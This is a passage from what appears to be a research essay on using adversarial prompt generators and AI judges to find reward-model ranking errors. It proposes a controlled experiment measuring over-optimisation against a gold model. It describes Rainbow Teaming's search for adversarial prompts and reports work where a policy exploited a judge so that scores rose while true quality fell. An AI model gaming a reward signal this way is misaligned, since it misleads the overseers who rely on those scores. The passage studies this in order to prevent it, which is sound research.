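Ambiguous prompts are harder to filter because users do send them. "Tell me about Mercury" could refer to the planet, the metal or the god. If half of users want the planet and half want the metal, neither answer is better on average, and the reward model should score them equally. Reward models and judges are likely to disagree about such pairs, so a search for disagreement will find many of them.

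Collecting several labels per pair can help identify these cases. If the developer keeps only pairs on which at least four of five judges agree, about 82% of clear pairs pass, but so do 38% of pairs on which opinion is evenly split. This also takes five times as many labels. The developer can instead let judges answer "it depends" and have the generator add the missing detail. That makes the comparison meaningful, but the reward model is then not trained on the ambiguous original, where the best response may be to ask what the user meant.

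### A single trick

The generator may also find one type of error and repeat it. Five hundred versions of "answer in one word" would use up the labelling budget while revealing only one fault. Zheng and colleagues' generator collapsed in this way until they rewarded it for diversity.

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for diverse adversarial prompts. It keeps a grid of prompts whose axes are the type of risk and the style of attack. A language model modifies an existing prompt to fit a chosen cell, and the new prompt replaces the one in that cell only if it is a more effective attack. A strong attack in one cell therefore can't replace the prompts in other cells. In a search for reward model errors, the axes might be the subject of the request and the kind of answer it calls for.

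A grid spreads labels thinly. With ten subjects and ten kinds of answer, it has 100 cells, so 500 labels provide only five for each. Somebody also has to choose the axes, and a fault unrelated to them may go unnoticed. Baldo and colleagues instead let their categories develop during training. In their system, a language model discards a proposed penalty if an active one already covers the behaviour. A similar check could group confirmed ranking errors by type and limit the labels used for each, though it would depend on the model identifying when two errors have the same cause.

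### The judge's own mistakes

Rewarding a generator for disagreement between the reward model and the judge also rewards it for finding the judge's mistakes. Suppose the reward model misranks 2% of pairs, the judge misranks 5%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 6.8% of pairs, and the judge is wrong in 72% of those cases. Retraining the reward model on the judge's choices would then introduce more errors than it corrected.

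The policy can exploit the judge too. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes work in which one model repeatedly judged another's outputs, and the judge's score could keep rising while the true quality fell. After enough rounds of retraining, the reward model may share the judge's weaknesses. Their scores would then match even where both were wrong, and the resulting fall in flagged pairs would look like success.

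A second judge with different weaknesses can confirm errors before the generator is rewarded for them. In the example, if the second judge also errs on 5% of pairs, independently of the first, requiring both to disagree with the reward model would raise the share of disagreements that are real errors from 28% to about 88%. Similar language models are unlikely to err independently, so the second judge should be an expert or, where possible, a program. The developer should also reserve a judge whose labels never enter training, because a judge that helped to train the reward model can't test it independently. Both precautions take expert time away from labelling new pairs.

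### Ordinary prompts

If hard cases dominate the training data, the reward model can get worse on ordinary prompts even when the labels are correct. For example, if most of the data came from prompts asking for brevity, a reward model that can detect only length would score short answers higher on all prompts. Pathmanathan and Huang's retrained reward models lost a little accuracy on ordinary text.

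Keeping all the old comparisons limits the damage, and it worked best for Wolf and colleagues. However, the amount of training grows with each round. Four equal rounds of data require ten rounds' worth of training in total, compared with four if each reward model used only the newest data. The developer can also test every new reward model on ordinary prompts and reject it if accuracy falls, but this requires a large test set. With 2,000 labelled pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a small loss could easily go unnoticed.

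### An experiment to settle the question

A fair test would compare ways of choosing prompts, with the same number of labels for each. The gold-model method of Gao and colleagues makes this practical, but the gold model must rank responses differently when a prompt requires a different kind of answer. Otherwise, new prompts can't reveal the errors that matter most here.

All versions of the experiment would start with the same policy and the same reward model, fitted to 10,000 comparisons on ordinary prompts. The experiment would run for four rounds, with 500 new labels in each.

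| Prompts | Where they come from | Pairs the judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Static | The original dataset | Random |
| Static with flagging | The original dataset | Flagged by the outside signal |
| Uniformly evolved | Rewrites of random prompts | Random |
| Regret-selected | Rewrites of prompts with high estimated regret | Random |
| Error-selected | Rewrites of prompts with confirmed ranking errors | Flagged by the outside signal |

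The experimenter would run each version twice, once retraining the reward model on the new labels and once leaving it fixed. With a fixed reward model, the first two rows are identical, which leaves nine versions. The error-selected version changes both the prompts and the choice of pairs, so without the second row, a benefit from the outside signal could look like a benefit from new prompts.

A weaker judge should supply the labels, and the gold model should be used only for evaluation. If the gold model also supplied the labels, the experiment couldn't reveal exploitation of the judge. Each round should restart from the initial policy and train well past the point where the gold reward peaks under static prompts. With eight runs of each version, as in most of the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, this takes up to 288 rounds of policy training. That is feasible with a small policy but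 would take a lot of compute with one of several billion parameters.

The main result would be the gold reward on held-out prompts, both at its peak and late in training. These should include ordinary prompts, prompts from real sources missing from the training data, and prompts from a generator not used in training. Retraining the reward model changes the scale of its scores, so proxy rewards would not be comparable between versions. The experimenter should therefore plot gold reward against KL divergence and training steps.

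If the reward model stays fixed, error-selected prompts should do harm, because the policy trains more often on prompts where the worse answer gets the higher score. If retraining the reward model reverses this, so that the gold model's score peaks higher or later than it does with static prompts and flagging, then evolving the prompts reduces over-optimisation. If the two methods do equally well, the outside signal is enough and the generator is unnecessary. If error-selected prompts give better results than regret-selected ones, and still do when the policy is tested on ordinary prompts, that would support searching specifically for ranking errors. A gold model can't show where it departs from human preferences, so the experimenter should then repeat the best version and the static version with flagging, using people as judges.
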